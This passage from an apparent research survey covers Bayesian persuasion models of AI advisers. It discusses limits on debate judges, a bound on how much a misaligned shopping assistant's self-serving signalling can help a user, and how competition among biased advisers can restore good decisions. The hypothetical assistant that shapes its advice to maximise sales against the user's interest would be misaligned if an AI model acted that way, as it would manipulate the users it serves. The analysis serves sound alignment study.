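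All of these studies used AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how people would judge a debate between current systems, especially on questions where the judge couldn't follow a complete argument.

### Three different limits

A judge may give the wrong verdict because of missing information, too little skill or time, or a systematic bias. Each limit has its own theory, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, more documents don't help a judge who can't interpret them.

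| Limit | Closest theoretical model | Experiments that come closest to isolating it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Kamenica and Gentzkow's Bayesian receiver | Reading tasks with a hidden passage |
| Lack of skill or time | The polynomial-time referee, and Liu's receiver who can't compute likelihoods | Kenton and colleagues' mathematics, coding and logic tasks |
| Systematic bias | Receivers with distorted updating rules | Farina and colleagues' selected evidence; judges with strong prior views |

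None of these studies fully isolates the limit it examines. A judge who reads quotations from a hidden passage also needs the skill to notice what a debater has left out. A receiver who is too optimistic about selected evidence may be biased or may just find the calculation hard, and both can produce the same guess.

An experiment can separate these explanations by removing one limit at a time. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) do this in a game where receivers judge whether an envelope is empty, based on a message that may come from a dishonest sender. One group learns what share of senders are dishonest. A second gets a slider that calculates the correct probability from the message and any assumed share. A third group gets both aids, and a fourth gets neither. If receivers with both aids still misjudge the envelope, neither ignorance of the share nor difficulty with the arithmetic can fully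 explain their errors.

In another persuasion experiment, by Au and Li and described by Fréchette and colleagues, senders chose the receiver's posterior directly, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. Behaviour still departed from the standard theory. Debate experiments rarely include controls of this kind. A useful one would give some judges the hidden passage and others extra time, and compare both with judges who hear a debate.

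### One misaligned adviser

Two theoretical models treat the AI system as the sender and a person as the receiver. The first, in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), has a single adviser whose interests differ from the user's. For example, a shopping assistant knows which of $n$ products suit the user. The user decides whether to buy each one and wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. The assistant wants the user to buy as many as possible, and commits to the signalling scheme that is best for itself.

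Let $p_i$ be the prior probability that product $i$ suits the user. Without advice, the user buys the products that are more likely than not to suit, and on average the user makes $R_0=\sum_i\max(p_i,1-p_i)$ correct decisions. Let $R$ be the average number of correct decisions under the assistant's best scheme. Yachbes and Tardos prove that $R$ is at most $\tfrac32R_0$.

The proof starts with a trade-off. For any product, count 1 if the user decides correctly and another 1 if the user buys. The total is 2 for buying a suitable product and never more than 1 for an unsuitable one, so it is at most 1 plus the number of suitable products, which is 1 or 0. If $S$ is the average number of purchases and $P=\sum_i p_i$, then adding over products gives

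$$R+S\ \le\ n+P.$$

The more the assistant sells, the less room there is for correct decisions. It remains to show that the assistant can sell a lot. Suppose it draws a fake state at random from the prior and shows the user the true state and the fake one without revealing which is which. The two are equally likely, so a user who buys when indifferent buys every product that suits in at least one of them. That happens for product $i$ with probability $2p_i-p_i^2$, which is always at least $p_i+\tfrac12\min(p_i,1-p_i)$. Since the minimums add up to $n-R_0$, the assistant's best scheme must satisfy

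$$S\ \ge\ P+\frac{n-R_0}{2},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R\ \le\ \frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

$R_0$ is at least $n/2$, because guessing each product separately is right at least half the time. Replacing $n$ with $2R_0$ gives the bound of $\tfrac32R_0$.

The assistant's advice can eliminate at most half of the mistakes that the user would make alone. This is an upper bound on the user's gain, despite the reference to guarantees in the paper's title. The only guarantee is that a Bayesian user does no worse than $R_0$, since they can always ignore the advice. If the products are independent of one another, the user gains nothing, as in the prosecutor's example. Correlation makes gains possible because the assistant then can't mislead the user about each product separately.

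Yachbes and Tardos show with six products how large the gain can be. Write the state as a string with 1 for each product that suits. It is 010111 with probability 0.3, 001000 or 111000 with probability 0.2 each, and 100011, 100101 or 100110 with probability 0.1 each. Five products then have an even chance of suiting the user and the third has a 40 percent chance, so $R_0=3.1$. The assistant's best scheme narrows the state down to two equally likely possibilities, chosen with more care than in the proof:

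| The user learns that the state is | Probability | The user buys | Average correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100101 or 100110 | 0.2 | 4 products | 5 |
| 001000 or 010111 | 0.4 | 5 products | 3.5 |
| 100011 or 111000 | 0.2 | 5 products | 4 |
| 010111 or 111000 | 0.2 | 6 products | 3.5 |

The assistant sells 5 products on average, and a linear-programming argument shows that no scheme sells more. The user makes 3.9 correct decisions, about 1.26 times as many as without advice (exactly $39/31$). The trade-off allows at most $6+2.9-5=3.9$ correct decisions, so no other scheme that is optimal for the assistant is better for the user. The best possible general bound is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

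### Several misaligned advisers

Competition can help the user much more. Suppose a doctor must choose between drugs A and B, and A is better for 30 percent of patients. A single AI adviser, built by A's manufacturer, gets a payoff of 1 if the patient receives the better drug and another 2 if the patient receives A. The adviser's best scheme is the prosecutor's, under which the doctor chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, the same as if she always prescribed B.

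Now B's manufacturer offers an adviser with the opposite bias, and the doctor picks whichever adviser leads to better prescriptions. The bonuses always add up to 2, so the two advisers' combined payoff depends only on how often the doctor is right. If the doctor were sometimes wrong, full disclosure would raise the combined payoff, so at least one adviser would gain by offering it and being picked. The doctor therefore always prescribes the better drug in any equilibrium.

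Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, who use a similar medical example, prove a general version. It requires some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs $U_i$, shifted by a constant $c$, to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff $u$ for every action and state:

$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,\omega)+c-u(a,\omega)\Bigr|\ \le\ \varepsilon,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

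No single adviser's preferences have to be close to the user's. If the user evaluates all the advisers and then consults only the best one, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. The same holds if the user talks to all of them, provided an aligned adviser could teach the user the best action.

Whether real AI systems meet the condition is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues generated 100 AI raters by rewording one prompt and tried to match the average human ratings of films. The best weighted combination had about 75 percent less squared error than the best single rater, though a plain average did worse than that rater. This supports the idea that a mixture can be much closer to the user than any of its members. But the theorem requires the mixture to be close for every action and state, which a small average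 error doesn't ensure.

If the advisers' errors were independent and centred on the user's true payoffs, enough advisers would satisfy the condition. With 10 actions and 100 states, getting $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05 with 99 percent confidence takes about 2,400 advisers under Collina and colleagues' bound. Systems trained on similar data probably share many errors, and adding more systems wouldn't average those errors away.

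Both models require difficult reasoning from the user. In the shopping example, the user must know the probability of each of $2^n$ states and how the assistant chooses its messages, and must work out from a message how likely each product is to suit them. Only the last step is easy, since the user buys any product that is at least as likely to suit them as not. In the model with several advisers, the user must also predict how a conversation with each adviser would go and choose the best questions. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user has to form correct posterior beliefs.

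They do consider a less strategic user, who reports honest beliefs in each round and then makes the random mistakes of the quantal response model. This user still updates by Bayes' rule. The result also assumes that the user's information and the advisers' largely overlap in value. With two actions, the bound on the length of the conversation is 600 trillion rounds for an estimation error of at most 0.1 with 99 percent probability.

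The students who guessed red only 57 percent of the time when it was the better guess were not users of this kind. Competition constrains the advisers only because an adviser who switches to honest disclosure wins the user over. If the user can't recognise the better adviser, no adviser has a reason to switch. A trial period could help, since the user could compare the advisers' records without interpreting their messages, but only for questions whose answers eventually become known.
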